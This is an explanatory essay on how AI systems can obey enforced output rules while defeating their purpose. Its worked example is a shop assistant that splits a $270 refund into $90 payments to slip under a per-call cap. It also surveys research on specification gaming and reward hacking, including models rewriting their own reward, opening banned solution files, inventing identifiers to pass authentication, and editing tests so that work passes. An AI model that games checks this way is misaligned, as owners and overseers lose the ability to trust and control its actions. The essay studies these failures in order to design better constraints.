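# How AI systems can obey a hard output rule and still defeat its purpose

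## Hard constraints, their letter and their purpose

A hard output constraint is a rule that an AI system cannot break, because a separate component checks each output before it takes effect and stops or corrects any that violate the rule. Engineers apply such rules to text that another program must be able to read, predictions of neural networks that steer machinery, machine-written programs, and software agents that can spend money. The rule may be a grammar, a numerical limit, a logical formula or a list of permitted actions. The guarantee covers only the rule as written, so a system can obey it fully and still cause the outcome its author was trying to prevent.

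A generator, usually a neural network, proposes outputs, and an enforcer blocks, masks or corrects those that break the rule. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer for networks that output numbers. The generator produces a raw vector, which may fall outside the safe range of some process variable. The enforcer then moves the vector in a series of small corrections into the feasible set, which contains all vectors that respect the limits. In language models, the enforcer often acts earlier and masks each next word or word fragment that would break a grammar (constrained decoding). For agents, it may remove unsafe actions before the agent picks one (a shield).

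Instead of using an enforcer, developers can penalize each violation during training, so the network learns to violate the rule less often. Goertzen and colleagues point out that penalties cannot guarantee compliance once the network is in use, especially on inputs unlike those it trained on. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), a paper on networks that work with explicit logical rules, similarly distinguishes methods that make rule-breaking outputs less probable from methods that provably give them zero probability.

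The hard guarantee in *HardNet++* holds under stated mathematical conditions and up to a tolerance. The violation shrinks exponentially with the number of correction steps, so a finite number of steps can leave a tiny violation. Comparing a requested sum with a spending limit is exact, so payments are a convenient example of what even a perfect guarantee does not ensure.

### The refund rule

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle complaints. The model can act only through one structured call, refund(order, amount, reason). An enforcer checks each call and rejects any amount above $100 unless a manager has approved it. The owner wants a person to review the claim before anyone receives more than $100 on an order.

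A customer claims $270. The assistant issues three refunds of $90. The enforcer checks each one, finds it under the limit and allows it, so the customer gets the full $270 and nobody at the shop has read the complaint.

The shop is invented, but its enforcer resembles ones designed for real payments. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, has a policy engine that runs eight checks on every request, beginning with a maximum amount per transaction. If an agent has several policies, a request needs to satisfy only one of them, and the protocol makes the human in charge responsible for not issuing policies that are too broad. *APort Vault* (2026) tests payment agents under policies of varying strictness, one of which combines a $500 ceiling, a single approved recipient and a daily cap. Unlike the shop's rule, a daily cap limits the combined total of payments, though an agent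 could still get around it by spreading the split refunds over several days.

### Letter, purpose and gap

The letter of a rule is the set of outputs that the rule as written permits. *Casper* (2026), which describes an enforcing layer for neural networks, defines this set as the members of $\mathcal{Y}$, the set of everything the network could output, that satisfy a set of constraints $\Pi$. The design goal is a layer that complies with $\Pi$ whatever network sits beneath it, and that needs no problem-specific engineering beyond the statement of $\Pi$. This is convenient, but the layer does not enforce any part of the rule writer's purpose that $\Pi$ leaves out.

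The purpose of a rule is the outcome its author wanted to secure or prevent. Let $L$ be the outputs the letter of the rule permits and $P$ the outputs whose results the author would accept. The two sets usually overlap a good deal. For example, a single $60 refund belongs to both, while a single unapproved refund of $270 belongs to neither, so the enforcer is right to stop it.

The gap is $L \setminus P$, the set of outputs that the letter permits and the purpose excludes. It includes the three $90 refunds. It also includes a $270 refund that a manager approved by clicking through a queue without opening the claim, because the rule requires approval but the owner wanted somebody to look at the claim.

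A rule is over-inclusive when $P \setminus L$ is non-empty, meaning that the rule forbids some outputs its purpose would allow. Suppose a warehouse clerk has examined the returned goods and confirmed that $150 is due. The owner would be content because a person has looked at the claim, but the enforcer rejects the payment because no manager has approved it. The same rule can thus be too loose in some cases and too strict in others. Lowering the cap to $50 would make the over-inclusion worse and would not prevent the splitting trick.

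Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the refunds on one order that no manager has approved. The enforcer requires $a_i \leq 100$ for each $i$ separately, but the owner wanted $a_1 + \dots + a_n \leq 100$ until somebody has looked at the claim. Three payments of $90 each meet the enforcer's condition, but their sum passes the owner's limit at the second payment, when it reaches $180. The call that does the damage may be identical to the harmless one before it, so an enforcer that checks one call at a time cannot tell them apart. The outputs that matter here are whole sequences of calls.

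Lawyers have long distinguished between a rule's letter and its purpose. *The Digest of Justinian* (1904), an English edition of the sixth-century compilation of Roman law, quotes the jurist Paulus as saying that anyone who does a forbidden thing transgresses the statute, while anyone who keeps to its wording but defeats its intention "commits a fraud on it". Ulpian, another jurist in the collection, compared this difference to the one between speech and intention. A third, Julian, thought the problem unavoidable because nobody can draft a statute that covers every case. He said that where a rule's meaning is clear, the magistrate should extend it to similar cases.

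The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with an over-inclusive rule in *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892). An 1885 act made it illegal to help bring foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired an English rector. The Court conceded that the contract fell within the letter of the act but held that the act did not cover it, because Congress had meant to stop the import of cheap manual labour. The precedents it cited included a Bologna law against drawing blood in the streets, which did not apply to a surgeon treating a man who had collapsed there, and a statute against breaking out of prison, which did not apply to a prisoner whose prison was on fire.

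The Senate committee that reported the bill in this case thought "labor and service" was too broad and would have preferred "manual labor". It left the wording alone for fear that the bill would fail that session, and trusted that others would read the words narrowly. Legislators can do that because judges later interpret the law, though lawyers dispute how freely judges should depart from the text. The shop's enforcer only applies the comparison it contains, and nobody interprets the rule when it runs.

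The closest legal parallel to the three refunds is the splitting of bank deposits. American financial institutions must report certain cash transactions to the government, and some people split their deposits to avoid a report. Congress outlawed this in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for anyone who splits transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, a 1994 amendment removed the need to prove willfulness, so prosecutors have to show only that purpose. The same deposits can therefore be legal or criminal depending on why a person split them.

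### Gaming a rule that nobody breaks

AI researchers call their version of fraud on a statute "specification gaming". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attributed the failure to the specification, because the learning algorithm had worked as it should.

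In that better-known version, the specification is a reward that the system is trained to increase. An enforced rule such as the refund cap works differently, because nobody trains the assistant to get as close to the cap as possible. The push towards $270 comes instead from the customer's claim or from an instruction to resolve complaints. The cap only limits how the assistant can reach that amount, and it still allows splitting the refund.

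A penalty and an enforcer also leave an auditor with different evidence. If the shop had relied on a penalty, the assistant might occasionally have paid out $270 in one refund, and an auditor could have counted those payments and worried about the number. Under an enforcer the rule is never broken, so the log of violations stays empty whether the assistant splits a thousand refunds or none. An auditor therefore can't tell from the empty log whether the assistant is defeating the rule's purpose. If the assistant had first tried a single refund of $270, the log would contain one blocked attempt, and most readers would take it as a sign that the enforcer was working.

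Benchmarks can also miss violations of a rule's purpose. In the levels of *APort Vault* where the policy allows only some recipients, a failure is an executed transfer to a recipient who is not on the approved list. This is a sensible test of whether an enforcer applies the policy, but it would not detect a series of permitted transfers that together defeated the policy's purpose.

### Three causes that look alike

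Three refunds of $90 look the same in the shop's accounts whatever caused them. The cause may be an error, a habit that training selected, or a choice by a system that understands the rule's purpose. A count of how often systems defeat a rule can support conclusions about intent or remedies only if it separates these causes. Better information may correct an error, a habit calls for different training, and a system that already understands the purpose does not need it explained.

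An assistant that appears to evade a rule may simply have made an error. For example, an assistant with a refund cap might refund three $90 lamps one at a time because the order lists them separately, not because of the cap. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave language models the role of a tax agent and a tax rule with an ambiguous "and" and "or", then recorded which rate each model applied. The smallest model sometimes applied the lower rate, which looked like loophole use, but the researchers traced this largely to the model picking the smaller number regardless of the rule. It also did poorly on unambiguous versions of the task.

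Training can also lead an assistant to defeat a rule's purpose without understanding it. Suppose the shop's developers trained the assistant on past complaints and rewarded it whenever a customer left satisfied. If some attempts happened to include split refunds and scored well, training would strengthen whatever had produced them. There is some evidence that training can do this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test of tool-using models in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a sibling model that had gone through further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to the same 13.9%. One pair of sibling models is weak evidence, and the survey calls it only suggestive.

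Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a more controlled experiment. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattery to falsifying a checklist, and then gave it access to a copy of its own training code. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without that training never did so in 100,000. The comparison shows that the training caused the behaviour, but both habit and choice may have been involved, because the researchers had told the model that it was in training and had given it a hidden scratchpad for planning.

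The best test for the last cause is to ask the model what the user meant. Choi and colleagues put models in charge of a stock of objects and told them to keep as many as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some". Giving exactly one object satisfies the literal request but shortchanges the user. When asked in a separate multiple-choice question whether the user wanted one object or more than one, 11 of the 14 models answered "more than one" every time. Llama-3.1-70B was among them, yet it gave a single object in 318 of 480 trials. Other models that understood the user's meaning were more generous, so understanding the purpose does not by itself show that a system will defeat it.

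As a further check, the researchers posed each tax rule twice, with the two rates swapped. A model with one fixed reading would gain in one version and lose in the other, while a model that chose its reading to suit itself would gain in both. They tested a card game with the same kind of ambiguity in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned furthest towards its own advantage, though it stayed far from full exploitation. The card game is the cleaner test, because many models judged that the government would prefer people to pay less tax.

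Forbidding a shortcut outright also helps to show why a system takes it, since a system that merely misjudged what the user would allow should stop once told. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and had software flag any model that used them. The rate of flagged use averaged 17.2% across 12 models and four kinds of shortcut. In a separate experiment with five models, instructions to follow the rules lowered the rate, and an explicit ban on hacking lowered it further, but not to zero. Ignorance of the user's wishes is unlikely to explain the shortcut use that remains under a ban. Some of it could still be accidental, because the software flags every reading of the hidden file, even by a model that was simply opening whatever it found.

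A system that can predict exactly what a checker will accept may never use that prediction. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures the ability and its use separately in models that write code. In its experiments, visible cheating appeared only in models that already showed a measurable ability to anticipate the checker. Tuning models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen that ability, while safety behaviour partly kept it from turning into cheating. Some of the scores come from other language models reading the first model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its output. Choi and colleagues give the same warning about their own results and take no position on whether models hold beliefs about anyone's intent. Their models, from 2024 and early 2025, were also interpreting instructions in plain words, with nothing enforcing them.

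## Why optimising under a rule leads to what the rule forgot

An enforced rule removes some of a system's options but doesn't change how the system ranks the rest. A system that picked its top-ranked option before the rule will pick the top-ranked option that remains, and nothing in that process favours the options the rule's author had in mind.

Let $s(y)$ be the score by which the system ranks an output $y$. If some output in the gap scores higher than every permitted output that serves the purpose, the best permitted output lies in the gap. The proof takes one line: the best permitted output scores at least as high as that output in the gap, and no output that serves the purpose does. With $L$ for the letter and $P$ for the purpose, as before,

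$$\max_{y \in L \setminus P} s(y) > \max_{y \in L \cap P} s(y) \;\Longrightarrow\; \arg\max_{y \in L} s(y) \in L \setminus P .$$

The size of the gap doesn't matter. If the system always picks its top choice, a single bad output in the gap does damage when the system ranks it first, while a million do none if they all rank below some acceptable output. This holds whether or not the system understands what the rule is for.

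### Three patches to the refund rule

Suppose the shop's assistant scores each option by how well it settles the $270 complaint. A single refund of $270 scores 10, three refunds of $90 score 9, $270 in store credit scores 8, asking a manager scores 6, refunding $90 with an explanation scores 4, and refusing scores 0. The three highest-scoring options all give the customer the full value before anyone has read the claim, which defeats the owner's purpose.

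With no rule, the assistant refunds $270 in one call. The owner caps each call at $100, and the assistant's best remaining option is three refunds of $90. The owner finds these in the accounts and caps the total refunded on an order at $100, which makes store credit the best option. The assistant asks a manager only after the owner adds that credit counts as a refund. The first two patches each lower the assistant's best available score by only one point, so each time it can replace the blocked option with one that scores nearly as well and is just as bad by the owner's standards.

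Real systems rarely pick the top option every time. In a common model of a weaker optimiser, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(b × score), where b measures the pressure towards high scores. At b = 0, all options are equally likely. The split refund is about 2.5 times as likely as a refusal at b = 0.1, and about 8,100 times as likely at b = 1. The table gives the probability that the assistant picks an option that defeats the rule's purpose.

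| Rules in force | Best permitted option | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One refund of $270 | 50% | 63% | 99% |
| $100 per call | Three refunds of $90 | 40% | 52% | 96% |
| Also $100 per order | $270 in store credit | 25% | 34% | 87% |
| Also credit counts as a refund | Ask a manager | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cap on each call lowers the failure rate by eleven points when optimisation is weak (b = 0.1), but by less than three when it is strong (b = 1). A weak optimiser spreads its choices around, so the number of bad options matters a good deal, while a strong optimiser's failure rate depends almost entirely on the most attractive bad option. A rule that leaves one attractive evasion open therefore looks better in trials with a weak optimiser than it will prove with a strong one.

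### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace that wording to Keith Hoskin and credit Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

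Goodhart's law usually comes up in discussions of rewards and performance targets, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) includes a formal model that starts from a constraint. A regulator cannot observe its true goal, so it picks a measurable proxy and a threshold and permits only the states that pass. The refund cap has this form, with the size of a single payment as the proxy and $100 as the threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant list four ways the link between proxy and goal can break and note that these often occur together.

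In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors that raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows roughly how large the errors are can adjust for them.

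Split refunds fit the extremal variant best. Before the cap, nearly every customer with a large claim was refunded in one payment, so payment size was a good guide to how much money left the shop unreviewed. Under the cap, large refunds are split into smaller payments, and in these new conditions payment size is no longer a good guide. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The change can be abrupt, which makes it hard to anticipate from ordinary cases.

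In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link, as when someone builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. In the shop, forty approval requests a day could lead managers to click through them, so that an approval no longer showed that anyone had read the claim. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which trained language models against a learned score, describes a similar case: if informative answers happen to be long, the score may reward length itself, and training then yields longer answers that are no better.

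The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goal, such as a customer who hears about the cap and files three complaints of $90 each. According to the 2022 work, its models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and its measured trends might break down once models could. More recent models have opened planted solution files despite an explicit ban, so that reassurance is now outdated.

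How much harm optimisation does depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. Write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the error. If both are normally distributed and independent, and the goal's variance is four times the error's, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula implies that about 80% of a very high proxy score comes from the goal. The correlation between proxy and goal still falls to zero among the top scorers, but the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy, so they call this case benign. The result can be much worse under a power law, which makes very large errors more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), show that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the expected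 goal shrinks towards its minimum as the proxy grows, because large errors occur with small values of the goal.

These tail results describe a system that keeps pushing the proxy up, but a cap gives no credit for doing so, and a refund of $10 passes just as one of $90 does. The results apply to a hard rule mainly through the score that the system maximises among the permitted options, since that score is itself a proxy for what the owner wants. The loss of detail applies to the rule more directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking partly to compression, where an evaluator gives the same score to behaviours that differ in ways people care about. An enforcer compresses further than most evaluators because it has only two verdicts.

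### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if switching from one policy (a complete way of choosing actions in every situation) to another can raise the proxy but lower the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

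"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. Rewarding the robot only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because increasing that reward can never make the house worse overall. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because it earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

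Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The argument is easiest if a policy may toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Take a policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both, and let a biased coin decide between them. Any other policy scores the same as this coin toss on the true reward at some bias, and on the proxy at some possibly different bias. If the two biases differ, a coin with a bias halfway between them does better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, the two biases must therefore match for each policy, so both rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to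 policies without memory by a different argument.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In the refund example, suppose most claims are honest, so that a refusal loses the shop a good customer, and the owner values asking a manager at 10, refunding $90 with an explanation at 6 and refusing at −10. After all three patches only these options remain, and the assistant's scores of 6, 4 and 0 put them in the same order. If the assistant can also randomise, it could ask a manager three times in four and refuse otherwise. This scores 4.5 on average, compared with 4 for always refunding $90, but its average value to the owner is 5, compared with 6. The pair is now hackable, although an assistant that maximised its score would still ask a manager every time.

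Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is perhaps too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They conclude that preventing hacking in practice means limiting either the possible policies or the optimisation. A hard rule limits the policies, so their theorem gives some support to using one. But for a finite set of policies, they prove only that a safe proxy exists, and the score the assistant already has may not be it. If an enforcer removes one action, the system can still randomise over the remaining ones, and the theorem applies to that smaller decision problem too.

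Their definition concerns whether a proxy could ever mislead. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines when it does so during training. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from the interior raises the true reward at first. When training reaches a face of the solid, it can only continue along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

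They tested this in small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, using the same exponential model of pressure as the table above and a second model for comparison. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as pressure increased. That figure depends on how they sampled the environments, so it is not an estimate of how often a deployed assistant would go wrong.

In the refund example, the average value to the owner also rises and then falls if the owner values store credit at 2 and the split refund at 0. With only the per-call cap in force, it is 1.6 at b = 0, peaks at about 2.6 near b = 0.2, and falls to 0.9 at b = 1. The early gain comes mostly from fewer refusals, which drop from 20% of choices to 6%. Over the same range, options that defeat the refund rule rise from 40% to 63% of choices, but an owner who watched only overall results would see the assistant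 improving.

Karwowski and colleagues' account concerns rewards, but it extends easily to hard rules because they can add faces to the solid. A badly placed rule can even cause the harmful turn. Suppose managers answered at once and asking them scored 9.5. With only the per-call cap in place, the assistant would always ask. If the owner then banned messages to managers after six o'clock, the highest-scoring permitted option every evening would be three refunds of $90.

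One remedy is to stop optimising early. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping point that provably avoids the fall in true reward. Stopping there prevented every such fall in their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the assumed limit is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

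Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts from a default policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants, and optimisation pressure determines how far it may move from that default. However little information the proxy carries about the designer's wishes, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than the default. The theorem assumes only that some of the defaults that seem equally good in advance turn out to be better than others. It shows that the right pressure exists but gives no method for finding it. A hard rule also works differently, since it removes some outputs and leaves full pressure on the rest.

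### The nearest unblocked strategy

The refund patches follow a pattern that alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. Once the AI is capable enough, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers attach a large penalty to that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it sets out to invent a new one. Later it considers paying humans to administer heroin, and then advertising the drug so that people take it voluntarily. Each plan is close to the last because whatever made heroin score well also makes similar plans score well.

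The programmers in Arbital's example use penalties, but a system searches for a neighbour in the same way under an enforcer. The search requires a system that selects for results, a domain too rich for anyone to check all the neighbours, and a rule author who cannot state exactly what they value. Something similar can happen without any skill. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some odd reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

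Around 1981, Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval war game. The rules required every fleet to reserve some of its tonnage for fuel tenders. Eurisko proposed using warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones, which the rules explicitly allowed. The organisers slowed the swap for the 1982 tournament, but Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. This is a single case reported by the program's author, but it involved hard rules patched by people who knew the game well.

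Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the Arbital entry that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something and then rule out bad solutions one at a time. He took the problem as a reason to reject that whole design, and expected people to work mostly on others. The reply was that any advanced system which picks the best of a rich set of options is likely to run into the problem, whatever its designers call it. The exchange did not settle whether capable systems will work that way. Christiano's objection is weaker for the enforcers discussed here, because an assistant trained to resolve complaints under a spending cap does have the design he criticised, a goal with exclusions added.

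A more constructive reply is to treat the patches as examples. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. From these two rules, the robot could infer that it should not break vases, and with more varied patches, perhaps that it should not damage people's belongings. This has some promise, since learned systems often extend a pattern beyond the examples they saw.

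Inferring a rule from patches works when the rule the owner wants is also the simplest one that fits the patches. If the owner signals approval by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits every example at least as simply as "do what the owner wants", and a system that learned the first rule would have reason to manipulate the owner. The learned model that holds the inferred rule can also misjudge a case, so an enforcer that applies the rule can guarantee only that every output has passed the model's test.

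### When patching ends

Arbital's example of a domain where patching works is noughts and crosses. Someone who forbids a program to play in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that playing in any of them doesn't amount to playing in the centre. More generally, patching ends if the gap contains finitely many outputs that score at least as high as the best acceptable one, each patch removes at least one of them, and no patch removes that best acceptable output. In the refund example, three outputs scored higher than asking a manager, so three patches were enough.

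The number of bad outputs matters less than this suggests. In whole dollars, there are more than $10^{80}$ ways to split $270 into a sequence of refunds of at most $100, and nobody could forbid them one by one. The cap on the order's total refund blocks them all because they share a feature the enforcer can compute. A rule's author can finish patching even in a very large domain if every high-scoring output in the gap shares a feature the enforcer can check.

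A rule that has been fixed can fail again when the system gains new options. If a developer connects the shop's assistant to a tool that ships replacement goods, and sending $270 worth of them scores 7, the best permitted output again defeats the rule's purpose, although no rule has changed. The same can happen when a more capable system discovers options that were always there. Arbital therefore recommends listing what a system may do rather than what it may not. That keeps new tools out by default, but permitted actions can still combine badly. For example, any sensible list would include a $90 refund, even though several such refunds together could defeat the rule's purpose.

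A patch can also make matters worse by removing acceptable outputs. If the owner, tired of interruptions, forbids the assistant to contact managers, the best acceptable option scores 4 instead of 6. An evasion that scores 5, which the assistant would previously have passed over, now outscores every acceptable option.

Marklund and colleagues argue that in complex environments, people can patch a particular failure once they know of it, but there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. Their example is a coding agent for an electricity grid, rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

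They support the claim with a lower bound on how much information a proxy must carry about the designer's wishes before a fully capable agent can safely maximise it. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, because any safe outcome the designer names may prove unreachable, so the designer needs to name alternatives. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome would take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

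The bound depends heavily on those inputs. Suppose maximising an arbitrary objective yields a value of 0.001, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the agent could reach any given outcome one time in a million. The formula gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many companies' policy manuals. The argument holds only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, and the basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Real purposes are more regular, since a refund of $271 is about as bad as one of $270. A second theorem assumes the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information would still be huge, though they leave other kinds of generalisation to later work.

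In the shop, the problem arises sooner and for a simpler reason. The three patches work only if asking a manager leads to somebody reading the claim. If managers approve requests without opening them, the best permitted option again leads to a $270 payment on a claim nobody has read. The next patch would have to distinguish approvals given after reading from approvals given without it, but the enforcer receives both as the same entry in the same field.

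## What a formal check can and cannot see

The shop's approval field fails because an enforcer's verdict depends only on the record it receives. Let $o(w)$ be the record that a situation $w$ produces. If $o(w) = o(w')$, the enforcer returns the same verdict in both situations, however elaborate its rule is. An approval produces the same record whether or not the claim was read, but the owner would accept it only if the claim was read, so the enforcer gets one of the two cases wrong. It can match the purpose exactly only if situations that produce the same record always deserve the same verdict.

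A better formula therefore doesn't help, but recording more information might. For example, the approval screen could log whether the manager opened the claim, and the enforcer could refuse approvals of unopened claims. Managers could still open claims and approve them without reading them, but unread approvals would probably be less common.

The simplest enforcers receive a single string, such as refund(4417, 90, "damaged"). This string is the same whether the item arrived broken or the customer invented the damage. Other enforcers also keep a log of earlier events or look up facts in another system, so they can apply rules that can't be checked from the string alone.

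### Five versions of the refund rule

The owner might write any of the rules below. They run from the least demanding for an enforcer to the most demanding.

| Rule | What the enforcer needs | What reveals a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 | The proposed call | One call |
| No more than $100 in refunds per order | The call and a running total | A series of calls |
| A refund only if the parcel was lost | A fact from a source the assistant cannot write to | A call and the courier's record |
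| No reply that reveals another customer's data | A comparison with what the assistant would have replied in other circumstances | Two possible runs |
| Only refunds a manager would approve | Judgement | A manager's opinion |

A cap per order requires a little memory. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses a payments assistant that must never send any recipient more than a fixed sum in a day. The gate in front of the payment tool stores one running total for each recipient and day instead of the whole history, and it takes the date from a trusted clock. The shop's cap has a weak point because the assistant itself writes the order number into the call. If it enters three different order numbers, the gate keeps three separate totals, and each stays below $100.

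In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a guard lacks this kind of memory. In 22 of 60 runs, a live agent took steps that the guard permitted individually but that together exceeded what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that considered how actions combine eliminated the failure. In a separate offline audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure they tried, which they attribute to the model's behaviour and not to any monitor.

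The lost-parcel rule fails if the enforcer relies on the assistant's report of the loss, because the assistant can write "lost" in the reason field to get a refund approved. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of failure in a benchmark of tool-using agents, where models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The enforcer can avoid it by checking the courier's tracking system directly. Ray's guarantee of exact enforcement holds only relative to a fixed list of facts that outside sources supply.

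A supplied fact can also be wrong or mean something slightly different. For example, the tracking system may show only that nobody scanned the parcel on delivery, which also happens when a driver forgets. A longer log adds another risk. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that more discriminating rules can depend on parts of the log that an attacker can write. If the shop's log includes customers' emails, a forged courier notice becomes part of the enforcer's evidence.

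Nobody has a formula for what a manager would approve. The owner can ask a manager each time, but the enforcer then checks for a recorded approval, which is again only a supplied fact. The alternative is a trained model that predicts the manager's answer and sometimes gets it wrong. Ray shows that the information such a model receives limits its accuracy. For any tolerated rate of missed violations, it must wrongly block at least a certain share of proper actions, and no combination of models with the same information can do better. This holds as long as blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes next.

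### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program step by step and stop it. Firewalls and operating-system kernels are monitors of this kind. Their decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

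A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can judge each run on its own. Since a program might end at any moment, the monitor can let a step through only if the run up to that point already complies. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a set $S$ of permitted runs is a safety property if every run outside it has a beginning that no continuation can repair:

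$$\sigma \notin S \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma_{\leq i}\,\tau \notin S,$$

where $\sigma_{\leq i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the run $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is any continuation. Schneider proved that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. The cap per order is one, because once the total passes $100 nothing that happens later can change the fact that it did. The term describes the form of a rule and not its merits. "Never refund a customer whose name begins with K" is a safety property too.

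"Every accepted claim is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the payment might still come. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, since the seller may do nothing.

Adding a deadline turns the claims rule into a safety property, because a claim still unpaid on day 15 proves that the shop has missed a 14-day limit. A halting monitor still can't enforce the rule, because stopping the assistant doesn't stop the clock. Being a safety property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of enforcement.

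Schneider describes his monitors as automata. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state called "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads one. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it then tries to send a message.

Schneider warns that this captures the informal rule only if the symbol for sending covers every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, the store credit in the refund example got through because the owner's definition of a refund left out one way of giving a customer $270.

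### Holding events back and adding them

Suppose the owner requires a ledger entry for every refund, and the assistant normally makes the entry just after paying. The run breaks the rule from the payment until the assistant makes the entry. A halting monitor must refuse the refund because the run might end in between, so it also blocks an assistant that would have made the entry.

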